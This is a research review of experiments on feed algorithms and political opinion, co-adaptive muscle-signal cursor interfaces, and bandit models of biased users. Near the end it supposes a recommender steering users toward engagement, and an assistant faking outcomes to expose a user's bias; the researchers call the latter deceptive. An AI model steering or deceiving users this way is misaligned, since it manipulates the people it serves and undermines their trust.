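In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed reorders these posts, hides some and adds posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid US users to keep to one randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. They didn't need X's cooperation, because users could switch feeds themselves. The final survey was completed by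 4,965 people, about 85 percent of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76 percent of these people used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. The random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for about half of the 1,206 people who had it off, and one that switched it off for about half of the 3,759 who had it on.

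### Switching the algorithm on and off

Switching the algorithm on made opinions on current issues more conservative, and switching it off did not make them more liberal. The effects in percentage points, each compared with people who kept their old feed, were:

| Outcome | Switched on | 95% interval | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
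| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |

None of the effects in the last column is distinguishable from zero. The intervals for switching on are wide, and most only just exclude zero, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policies and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would take someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. The effect seemed to come mostly from Republicans and Independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

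The group that switched off was three times as large as the group that switched on, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect. Its index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, again in the conservative direction, with a standard error of about 0.02. That rules out a move of 0.12 back in the liberal direction. If the two switches had equal and opposite effects, their estimates would add up to roughly zero, but they add up to 0.14, almost three standard errors from zero.

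Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarization). Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such attitudes are too rigid to change much in a few weeks.

### The follows stay

The accounts that people follow may partly explain the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see under each setting. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 20 percent more conservative posts, 3 percent more liberal posts, 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organisations.

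People who had just switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and these follows changed their chronological feeds too. After the seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This is a 60 percent increase, though the interval for the 9-point difference runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

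Suppose the algorithm leads each user to follow one new activist a week until the user follows ten, and that nobody unfollows anyone. After a seven-week experiment, users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm follow seven activists, and those who stayed on the chronological feed follow none. Long-standing users of the algorithm already follow ten, and they still follow ten after switching it off. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off would find no effect on follows, even though the algorithm caused all of them.

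A recommender that treats follows as evidence of taste would partly be measuring its own earlier effect. Gauthier and colleagues switched some users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. By the end, 11.7 percent of them followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the algorithm made nobody unfollow such accounts, nearly a third of the switched users who followed one did so because of the algorithm. This estimate is rough because only 556 people in this part of the experiment shared their account names. The follow list alone would not show which of those followers had wanted conservative posts all along.

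It is less clear how much the follows contribute to the asymmetry in opinions. Opinions might also persist without them, since people don't usually return to an old view when they stop hearing arguments for the new one. Gauthier and colleagues did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. An experiment that restored some users' old follow lists when it switched the algorithm off could separate the two explanations.

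The two groups may also have differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, had more education, and more often used X for news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but the researchers acknowledge that a trait they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it.

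### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effects on political attitudes. Academics ran them with Meta, the platforms' owner, during the 2020 US election. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual ranking with chronological order for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior...*, 2023).

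According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics at New York University, 2023), participants with the usual feed spent 73 percent more time per day on the platforms than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more. The chronological feed thus cut participants' time by about a fifth. On Facebook, it also increased political content by 15 percent and content from untrustworthy sources by 69 percent, and reduced uncivil content by 43 percent. It did not significantly change political knowledge or polarization, either affective or on the issues.

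A second experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This more than halved the share of political news and reduced what people knew about the news, again without a significant effect on polarization.

The third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. Among 23,377 users, these sources provided 54 percent of what the control group saw and 36 percent of what the treated group saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. The experiment could have detected an effect somewhat larger than the one on X, but might have missed an effect half that size.

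*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) questions the practice of assuming that experiments are less biased when they conflict with observational studies, and mentions claims that the Meta experiments "rule out" moderate effects of the platforms. The limit of 0.12 applies to the effect of cutting like-minded content by one third for three months, not to the effects that such content had on users in earlier years.

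All three experiments removed something from a feed people were used to, so they resemble switching off the algorithm on X. This was partly for ethical reasons. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content because earlier research had linked it to polarized attitudes, which made increasing it harder to justify. If researchers avoid adding content they suspect is harmful, they will mostly run experiments that can't detect effects that persist after the content is removed.

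### Twenty-three minutes of recommended videos

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did increase the slant of what people saw, though only briefly. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they describe four experiments with 8,883 participants on a website that looked like YouTube. The first three worked as follows:

1. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage.
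2. About a week later, they watched a first video on that topic. People with clear views got a video from their own side, and moderates got one from a randomly chosen side.
3. The site then offered four real YouTube recommendations. In the balanced version, two agreed with the video the participant had just watched and two opposed it. In the slanted version, three agreed and one opposed.
4. Participants picked a video, watched it or skipped ahead, and received four new recommendations, for up to five videos in all.
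5. They answered the policy questions again.

The slanted version raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives, but it hardly changed people's opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. An effect of 0.04 is equivalent to 16 percent of people moving one step on every five-point question. Only the third experiment found significant shifts in opinion, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative.

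But the difference between the two versions was small. People chose at most four videos, so a change of 6 to 12 percentage points is about a quarter to half of one video per person. Even replacing a whole video can have too little effect on opinions to detect. When the recommendations were balanced, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with about the same opinions as those who started with a liberal one. Their opinions shifted slightly when the recommendations were slanted, but in that case the first video also influenced which videos they chose later.

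The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations radicalise people by becoming more and more extreme. Participants watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect on opinions. In Liu and colleagues' data, real YouTube recommendations did not escalate, and the most extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

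Exposure averaged 23 minutes in Liu and colleagues' study, compared with a median of 101 seconds in the comparable experiments they reviewed from ten years of the journal *PNAS*. But they can't rule out effects that take months or occur only in a small, susceptible group. The recommendations also depended only on the video just watched, and a system that learns about a user from months of viewing might influence that user differently.

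### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Algorithm switched off | 3 months | None detected |
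| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | None detected, at most 0.12 standard deviations |
| Liu and colleagues, YouTube-like site | Slanted instead of balanced recommendations | 23 minutes | Mostly none detected |

The Center for Social Media and Politics says three months may have been too short. Duration alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the seven-week experiment in the table found an effect and the longest ones didn't. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reranked the feeds of 1,256 X users for only ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, and moving posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity up or down changed users' affective polarization. Longer experiments may still be necessary to undo the effects of years of use.

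The choice of outcome explains part of the difference. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on views about current issues but, like the researchers who studied Facebook, none on affective polarization. Measures of polarization can also miss a shift that everyone shares. If a liberal at −1 and a conservative at +1 both move 0.1 to the right, they are still 2 apart. But the choice of outcome can't explain why switching off the algorithm on X had no effect, because Gauthier and colleagues asked both groups the same questions.

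X's algorithm showed more political posts than its chronological feed, while Facebook's showed fewer. Switching on Facebook's algorithm for new users might therefore have little effect on their politics, or a different effect from the one on X. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effect on X depends on the period and on the owner's preferences.

Prior exposure fits the results from both X and Meta's platforms, since every experiment that removed the algorithm for people used to it found no change in their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues also see some support for this explanation in experiments where people stopped using a platform altogether, which cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes a similar experiment in which people left Facebook or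 Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the researchers' preregistered threshold for significance. Deactivation also removes everything else on the platform, so these results can't show whether losing the followed accounts caused the effects.

The small change in what people watched seems to explain the YouTube results better than prior exposure does. To test whether prior exposure explains the Facebook results, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for people who had not used it before.

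### What people engage with and what they say they want

The experiments above measured whether a feed changes people. Even a feed that doesn't change them may estimate their preferences wrongly. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the top ten from the user's algorithmic feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

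Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and its selection made people feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. If Twitter judged by time spent, it would conclude that the algorithm gave people what they wanted, but users' ratings of the political tweets contradict this.

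Replies may be one cause. To rank posts, X predicts how likely a user is to like, repost or reply to each one, and it has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. Suppose a user likes 20 percent of the posts they agree with and never replies to them. The same user never likes posts they object to, but replies angrily to 1 percent of them. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, a post they agree with scores 0.20 and one they object to scores 0.27. The service therefore shows the user more posts they object to and receives more angry replies, which seem to confirm its ranking.

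Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) propose a loop of this kind in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*. They asked 715 US users of X about their values and used a language model to identify the values in posts from accounts they followed. The posts tended to match the users' values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values that made the algorithm more likely to promote a post tended to conflict with the users' own (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched users' values better than replies did. However, the data on individual engagement came from only 149 people over 24 hours, and Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether replies cause the mismatch.

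Asking people what they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues reranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user said they wanted to see, the result was less angry and partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side in the tweets stayed about the same. A platform with more posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

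The answers also describe what users want now, after years of using the feed. Stated preferences can correct for angry replies being counted as interest, but not for a change in what the user wants. Milli and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their baseline, the chronological feed. The algorithm influences whom people follow, so over time it changes that feed too. If it leads people to follow angrier accounts, for example, the comparison understates how much anger it adds in total.

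### What random assignment identifies

These experiments identify the average effect of one feed compared with another, for people with a certain history and over a certain period, which the log of a single feed could not do. They don't identify the effect on each person. Of the people who switched to X's algorithm, 25.2 percent considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If we take the estimate at face value, the algorithm changed the answers of at least a fifth of the people in the first group who held this view. The experiment can't show which people these were, so a service that wanted to restore each person's uninfluenced opinion would not know whose opinion to restore.

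The experiments also don't show what would happen if everyone switched. While a few thousand people try a different feed, other users keep writing the posts that the old algorithm rewards. Milli and colleagues note that such experiments therefore can't measure how ranking changes what people write. Iyer mentions a similar explanation for the results on Facebook and Instagram. The friends of people with a chronological feed still had ranked feeds, which could have influenced what those friends shared.

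The experiments also don't identify the taste a user would have had with no feed. The chronological feed is still a feed, and it shows posts from accounts that the algorithm led people to follow. Deactivation removes the feed for a few weeks, but not the opinions and habits people formed while using it. People may also replace the feed they lost with another one. Iyer reports that participants in Guess and colleagues' experiment spent more time on TikTok and YouTube after losing the algorithmic ranking.

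A platform could learn more by randomly assigning feeds to people when they first sign up and keeping some of them off the platform for comparison. That would identify the average effect on new users. It is too late to make this comparison for people who have already used a feed for ten years, because no similar group was randomly kept off it during that time.

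## A cursor driven by muscle signals: user and machine adapting together

Researchers who study feeds have to ask users what they want or infer it from clicks. In a laboratory, researchers can assign the goal, such as keeping a cursor on a moving target. That removes one unknown, but the user and the machine are each still learning how the other responds, which engineers call co-adaptation.

In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2024), Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues had 14 people steer a cursor with the muscles of one forearm. They reported that a model from game theory predicted how user and machine would adapt to each other, and that the machine's settings could shape the user's behaviour. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026, and a critic objected the same year that the experiment can't show how the users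 adapted.

### How the interface learns

The fullest account of the experiment is the lead author's thesis, Madduri (2024), *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*. A patch of 64 electrodes recorded muscle activity, and a decoder turned it into cursor velocity. The decoder was a 2 × 64 table of numbers for how much each electrode's signal affected the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity.

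Each trial lasted five minutes and began with a random decoder, so participants had little control at first. About every 20 seconds, the software updated the decoder in two steps:

1. It calculated which decoder would have worked best over the last 20 seconds, assuming that the user had been trying to move the cursor straight to the target. The best decoder minimises the squared velocity errors plus a penalty on the size of its own entries.
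2. It mixed this decoder with the old one. In slow trials the mixture was 75 percent old and 25 percent new, and in fast trials the reverse.

After four updates, the random starting decoder still makes up 32 percent of the mixture in a slow trial and 0.4 percent in a fast one. Madduri combined the two learning rates with two penalties, one ten times the other, and two starting decoders. Every participant completed all eight combinations twice.

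Users turn what is on the screen into muscle activity by a rule called the encoder, the counterpart to the machine's decoder. Researchers have to estimate the encoder because, unlike the decoder, it isn't stored in the software. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023) note in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* that engineers have full knowledge of only one of the two learners, the machine.

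### Two cost functions

The model is easiest to follow in one dimension. Suppose the target is at a distance of 1. The user responds with muscle activity E, and the decoder multiplies it by D, so the cursor moves by DE and misses the target by 1 − DE. User and decoder each have a cost:

- User: (1 − DE)² + λ_E E²
- Decoder: (1 − DE)² + λ_D D²

The first term is the same for both. The second penalizes effort, meaning muscle activity for the user and large entries for the decoder. Each side keeps adjusting its own number to reduce its own cost. They can settle at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of values at which neither side can reduce its cost by changing only its own value.

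All equilibria other than D = E = 0 have DE positive and satisfy DE = 1 − √(λ_E λ_D) and E/D = √(λ_D/λ_E). If both penalties are 0.1, D and E are both 0.95 and the cursor covers 90 percent of the distance. If the designer raises the decoder's penalty to 0.4, D falls to 0.63 and E rises to 1.26. The user then contributes more and the decoder less, and the cursor covers 80 percent of the distance.

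Madduri's two main predictions from this were that a heavier penalty on the decoder should make users put in more effort, and that a decoder that learns too fast for its user should disrupt the adaptation. The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which D and E are both negative, so the starting decoder might determine which solution the user and decoder reach.

### What happened in the experiment

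Tracking improved more in slow trials than in fast ones. The penalty and the starting decoder had no detectable effect on the improvement. As predicted, the decoders were smaller and the users' estimated encoders were larger with the heavier penalty. The starting decoder had only subtle effects, although the model predicted that users might completely reverse the relationship between their muscles and the cursor.

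The experiment tested some of this only weakly. Madduri had tried three learning rates in pilot experiments and found that only the fastest impaired control, so the result for learning rates was roughly known beforehand. Madduri also chose the two penalties so that they would not affect tracking error.

The model also leaves out the cursor's speed, which was higher with the lighter penalty. Madduri's data suggest that some participants responded to the lighter penalty by relaxing their muscles and keeping the cursor's speed about the same, others by keeping up their effort and moving the cursor faster, and the rest by doing some of both. The task specified where to put the cursor but not how much effort to use, so part of what participants wanted remained unknown.

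### Did the user change, or only the situations?

To estimate the encoder, Madduri fitted a linear regression to each 20-second window, predicting the 64 muscle signals from the target's position and velocity and from the cursor's position and velocity errors. Changes in the coefficients from one window to the next were evidence that the user was adapting.

Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, argues against this reading:

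1. The regression summarises how the user responded to the situations that occurred in the window.
2. The decoder helps determine which situations occur. With a good decoder, for example, large errors are rare.
3. When the decoder changes, the fitted encoder may therefore change even if the user follows the same rule as before.
4. A change in the fitted encoder is therefore not enough to show that the user adapted.

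Whether the third step holds depends on the user. Suppose a user's muscle activity is 2x plus random noise, where x is the present error and the noise is unrelated to it. The regression gives a slope of about 2 whether the errors have a standard deviation of 1 or 0.5. Smaller errors make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. For a linear user like this one, the regression recovers the true rule whatever the decoder does, as long as the errors vary.

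Now take a user who responds with x³, hardly reacting to small errors and reacting strongly to large ones. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, the best-fitting line through the responses has a slope of

average of x⁴ ÷ average of x² = 3 × the variance of the errors

With a standard deviation of 1, the slope is 3. If the decoder improves and the standard deviation halves, the slope falls to 0.75, so the user seems to respond four times more gently even though their rule is still x³.

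Other users would produce the opposite illusion. If someone always pushes towards the target with the same force, regardless of distance, halving the errors doubles the fitted slope from 0.8 to 1.6.

Waggoner's argument therefore applies to users whose responses are not proportional to the error, which probably includes most people to some degree. It also offers another explanation for Madduri's finding that fitted encoders changed more in slow trials than in fast ones. Madduri suggests that the fast decoders may have changed too quickly for users to keep up. But tracking also improved more in slow trials, so the situations users faced changed more too, and a cubic user who never adapted could show the same pattern.

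### What the theorem proves

Waggoner also proves a theorem about a different question. It compares a user with a fixed linear rule to one whose rule varies within each window but yields the same regression coefficients. For example, one user might respond to an error x with 2x throughout, while another responds with 3x for ten seconds and x for the next ten. If the errors are equally spread in both halves, the fitted slope is 2 for both users.

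The theorem's construction therefore shows that a user who changes can look like one who doesn't. Madduri's interpretation could be wrong in the reverse case, where a fixed user appears to change, as the cubic user does.

The log still contains enough information to tell the two users apart. They have the same fitted slope but different records of muscle activity, and an analyst who fitted each half of the window separately would find slopes of 3 and 1. The theorem shows only that fitting one regression per window discards information, which would be true even if the decoder never changed.

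The construction has more force in one case, when two of the measured quantities move together throughout a window. The regression then can't separate the user's responses to them, just as the factory record could not separate a from b. Suppose the cursor is stuck in a corner of the screen. The target's position and the cursor's position error then differ only by a constant, so nobody can tell which of them the user is responding to. The software returned a stuck cursor to the centre after 3.33 seconds, so this should not have lasted for a whole window.

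### The muscle signal on both sides of the equation

The regression worked for the linear user because the noise in the muscle activity was unrelated to the error used to predict it. One of Madduri's predictors, the velocity error, breaks this condition. It is the target's velocity minus the cursor's, and the decoder computes the cursor's velocity from the same muscle activity that the regression predicts.

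With a single muscle signal u and a target velocity r, the velocity error is r − Du. Simple algebra then gives

u = (1/D) × r − (1/D) × (r − Du)

This is true for every user, including one who twitches at random. A regression of u on the target velocity and the velocity error will therefore return the coefficients 1/D and −1/D. It recovers the inverse of the decoder, much as regressions in the factory could recover the inverse of the controller. If the decoder's entry falls from 1 to 0.5, both coefficients double in size, even though the user's behavior hasn't changed.

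With 64 signals, the algebra fixes only the two combinations that move the cursor, which are also the ones Madduri used to judge the loop. In the thesis, ideal tracking requires the decoder times the target-velocity part of the encoder to equal 1 in each direction, with no crossover between directions. The algebra produces this result without help from the user.

If the recorded data had followed the algebra perfectly, the fitted encoder would have reproduced the cursor's velocity exactly. Instead, it explained about 75 percent of the variation, perhaps because of small timing differences or a cursor held at the edge of the screen. It is therefore unclear how much users contributed to the observed progress toward ideal tracking. The same doubt applies to the finding that users worked harder when the decoder had a heavier penalty, because a smaller decoder tends to make the fitted encoder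 larger. Comparing the muscle signals themselves would be more convincing.

### Evidence that doesn't need the encoder

Madduri also directly compared muscle activity at the start and end of trials for each direction the user was trying to move. The size of the change was significantly above zero for all 14 participants. But a size can't be negative, so random variation alone would make this test significant.

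The repeated trials give better evidence that users learned. In the second half of the session, participants faced the same eight combinations of learning rate, penalty and starting decoder as in the first, but their errors in the middle and at the end of trials were lower. Since the software followed the same rules in both halves, the improvement most likely came from the users. The comparison doesn't show what they learned or how their effort changed.

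A person who only wants to move a cursor may not care whether they or the decoder improved, but in rehabilitation the difference matters a great deal. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, quotes Sam Burden, one of the senior authors, on the possibility of interfaces that elicit muscle activity that is hard to command or instruct. A therapist using such an interface would need to know that the patient's muscles had changed and not just the decoder.

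Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder, independent of what the user does. This is the excitation that engineers used in the factory. The changes would separate quantities that otherwise move together and show how the user responds to situations that the decoder's normal updates rarely produce.

Random changes alone would not solve the problem of the cubic user, though, because the slope of a straight line fitted to that user's responses would still depend on the spread of the errors. The analyst would also have to fit a curve, or compare responses to errors of the same size early and late in the trial. And large random changes may alter how the user learns.

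Waggoner also suggests modeling the user's hidden state explicitly, with restrictions on how it can change, and running longer experiments in which the decoder restarts less often. Madduri and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### One goal, four outcomes

The behaviour a user settles on depends on how the machine adapts, even when researchers know the user's goal exactly. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) showed this in three online experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their action h and on a hidden action m, which the machine set according to a different objective.

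In the first experiment, the machine kept moving m in the direction that lowered its cost, at one of seven speeds. At speed zero, m stayed at −0.2. The person's best response was then h = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium, and people's actions were close to it. At the highest speed, the machine copied the person's action almost at once, so that m = h. People then did best by taking the copying into account, and they moved to about 0.2. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the person as leader and the machine as follower.

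In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people reacted to its actions. It ran two 20-second trials that differed only by a constant added to m, then divided the change in the person's action by the change in its own. In theory, the first ratio is −0.2, so people move back by 0.02 when the machine moves forward by 0.1. The machine then chose the best rule for responding to someone with the ratio it had estimated, and repeated the procedure ten times. People adapted to each new rule, and the two sides moved towards a point at which each side's prediction of how the other responds is correct. The shift was statistically significant in both sides' response rules, but not in their actions.

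In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different rules of the form m = L × h, compared its own costs, and adjusted L in the better direction, without estimating people's reactions. After ten rounds, its cost was not significantly above the lowest possible value. In theory, it reaches that minimum with L = 5/11. Under that rule, any move away from h = 0 makes the person's bar taller, so the person does best by staying at 0, where the machine's cost is lowest.

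The predicted outcomes, with costs calculated from the published formulas, are:

| How the machine adapts | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't move | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the person almost at once | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Learns how people react | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts its rule to lower its own cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.096 | 0.000 |

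The person's cost is lowest, at zero, when h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, but none of the four machines leads there. An observer who assumed people settled on the action they liked best would infer four different preferred actions, all wrong. People would also seem to have changed their preferences between machines, although their goal stayed the same.

The third machine steered people without any model of what they wanted. It needed only its own cost function and two trials at a time, and it worked because people responded sensibly to each rule. A recommender could in principle steer its users the same way, by comparing the engagement produced by two policies.

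Participants played short games for a payment of two dollars, and Chasnov and colleagues chose the cost functions so that the equilibria would be far apart. With only 20 people per experiment, a result that isn't significantly different from the prediction may still be noticeably different from it. In the third experiment, the machine's final rules did differ significantly from the predicted one.

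### Does the decoder have to adapt?

If a changing decoder makes the user harder to understand, a designer might prefer a fixed one. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) proved in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under certain assumptions, a fixed decoder can match the final performance of one that adapts. However the user and decoder adapt, they end up with some pair of encoder and decoder. A designer who can work out the best pair can give the user that decoder from the start, and the user then only has to learn the matching encoder.

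For example, in the one-dimensional model with both penalties at 0.1, co-adaptation leads to D = E = 0.95. If the designer instead fixes D at 0.95, the user's best response, D/(D² + 0.1), is also 0.95.

But the designer needed to know the user's penalty to calculate that decoder. Merel and colleagues assume that the designer knows what the user is trying to achieve and which encoders the user can learn, that the best encoder-decoder pair can be computed, and that the user learns well. In their main case, the user tries to minimise squared error, the encoder is linear, and the decoder is a Kalman filter whose settings have stopped changing. They point out that uncertainty about these assumptions also makes it hard to tune an adaptive decoder.

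The result concerns only the final performance of user and decoder. A decoder that starts at random and adapts can give a new user control within minutes, before anyone has measured that user's muscles. Signals also change over months of use, so the best decoder today may not be the best next year. *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) describes this instability as a considerable challenge for devices used for long periods, and one reason engineers developed co-adaptive methods.

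### Checking an estimate against an assigned goal

Recommenders have no equivalent of the on-screen target in a tracking task. With a target, researchers can measure how far off the cursor is, and they can change the goal to see whether their estimate of it changes too. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026) describes such a test, in which ten people tracked a target with a machine that continually estimated how much weight each of them put on accuracy. They received instructions on a monitor to be active for one minute and passive for another. The estimated weight rose to a plateau within about the first 15 seconds of the active phase and dropped rapidly in the passive phase.

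That confirms the direction of the estimate but not its exact value, since nobody knows how much a person told to be active cares about accuracy. The check also works only while researchers set the task. At home, users choose where to move the cursor, and the software is no longer given the target. To keep updating the decoder, it has to infer the user's intention from movements that the decoder helped to produce.

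## An assistant that learns from a user's choices

An assistant that picks restaurants or films usually has to infer what the user wants from their past choices. But people can misjudge their own experiences, and then their choices are a poor guide to what serves them well. Biechy and colleagues proved that choices alone can't always reveal such a bias.

The model is a bandit problem. In each round, the user picks one of several options, which succeeds or fails with a fixed probability that the user doesn't know. The user learns by Thompson sampling. The user has a probability distribution over each option's success rate, draws one random value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. The user usually picks options that have done well. An option the user has rarely tried has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes the highest. As the evidence grows, the distributions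 narrow and the user normally settles on the best option.

### Two users who choose alike

Suppose one café serves a good meal 50 percent of the time and another 80 percent. A biased visitor registers 90 percent of the good meals as good, and takes 30 percent of the bad meals for good ones. The rates this visitor perceives are:

- First café: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60
- Second café: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

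An unbiased visitor whose two cafés really do serve good meals 60 and 78 percent of the time chooses in exactly the same way. The proof goes round by round:

1. Both visitors start with the same beliefs, so their first choices have the same probabilities.
2. Whichever café they pick, they remember a good meal with the same probability.
3. Visitors with the same memories have the same beliefs, so their next choices also have the same probabilities.
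4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 shows that memories of any length have the same distribution, and so do the choices, which are part of them.

In simulations of up to 800 rounds, two trained classifiers and the best possible decision rule all identified the biased user about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. An observer who also saw the real outcomes could tell the users apart.

An assistant may not need to know which visitor it has, because both come to prefer the second café, which is better for both. With this bias, the perceived rate is 0.3 plus 0.6 times the true rate, so the order of the options never changes. The order reverses if the user mistakes failures for successes more often than they recognise real successes. Someone who recognises 30 percent of good meals and mistakes 80 percent of bad ones for good perceives a rate of 0.55 at the first café and 0.40 at the second.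 This visitor settles on the first café, which is worse, and an assistant that learns from the visits will keep booking it.

### Making the favourite option fail

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues assumed that the more confident users are in an option, the more often they mistake its failures for successes. They proved that such a user may pick an inferior option forever.

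In one simulation, four options succeeded 50, 80, 60 and 30 percent of the time, and users started out favouring the first. After 1,000 rounds, the biased users' shortfall from always picking the best option was 17 times that of the unbiased users, and about 46 percent of the biased users were stuck on the first option. But the simulated bias is very strong, since biased users at their starting confidence already mistake 89 percent of the first option's failures for successes.

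The observer can detect confirmation bias by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. Suppose a user expects the option to succeed 83 percent of the time, based on little experience. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects 23 percent and will probably switch, while a user who took every failure for a success expects 95 percent and stays. In the simulations, the observer could then identify the user's type from the next choice with 95 percent accuracy. Reaching that accuracy took 16 rounds when the observer also forced the user to keep picking the option. It took 27 rounds when users chose freely and the option failed whenever they picked it, but unbiased users then experienced only about ten failures.

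The biased users in that test initially mistook 99.97 percent of failures for successes. When that share started at 89 percent, the forced version needed 24 rounds, and the free version did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds.

The test also assumes that the observer knows how much experience the user's confidence is based on. An unbiased user who expects an 83 percent success rate based on about sixty earlier tries would still expect 66 percent after the 16 failures. Such a user might well reasonably stay, and the observer would wrongly conclude that they were biased.

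Biechy and colleagues prove that choices are uninformative about the café visitor's fixed bias, but their test using forced failures is for confirmation bias. Together, these results therefore don't show that forced failures reveal a bias that choices alone can't. Whether choices alone can reveal confirmation bias is an open question. The test also misses some fixed biases. A visitor who overlooks some good meals but never takes a bad one for good sees each forced failure just as their unbiased counterpart does, so the two continue to behave identically.

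No humans took part in these experiments. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen failures in a row would frustrate people and might drive them away. An assistant that faked the failures would also deceive its users. The researchers therefore want fabricated outcomes prohibited, and suggest studying consenting people in low-stakes settings, with counter-evidence that participants can verify.

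### Users who are still finding out what they like

People without biases can also choose badly while they are still learning what they like. A viewer may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices.

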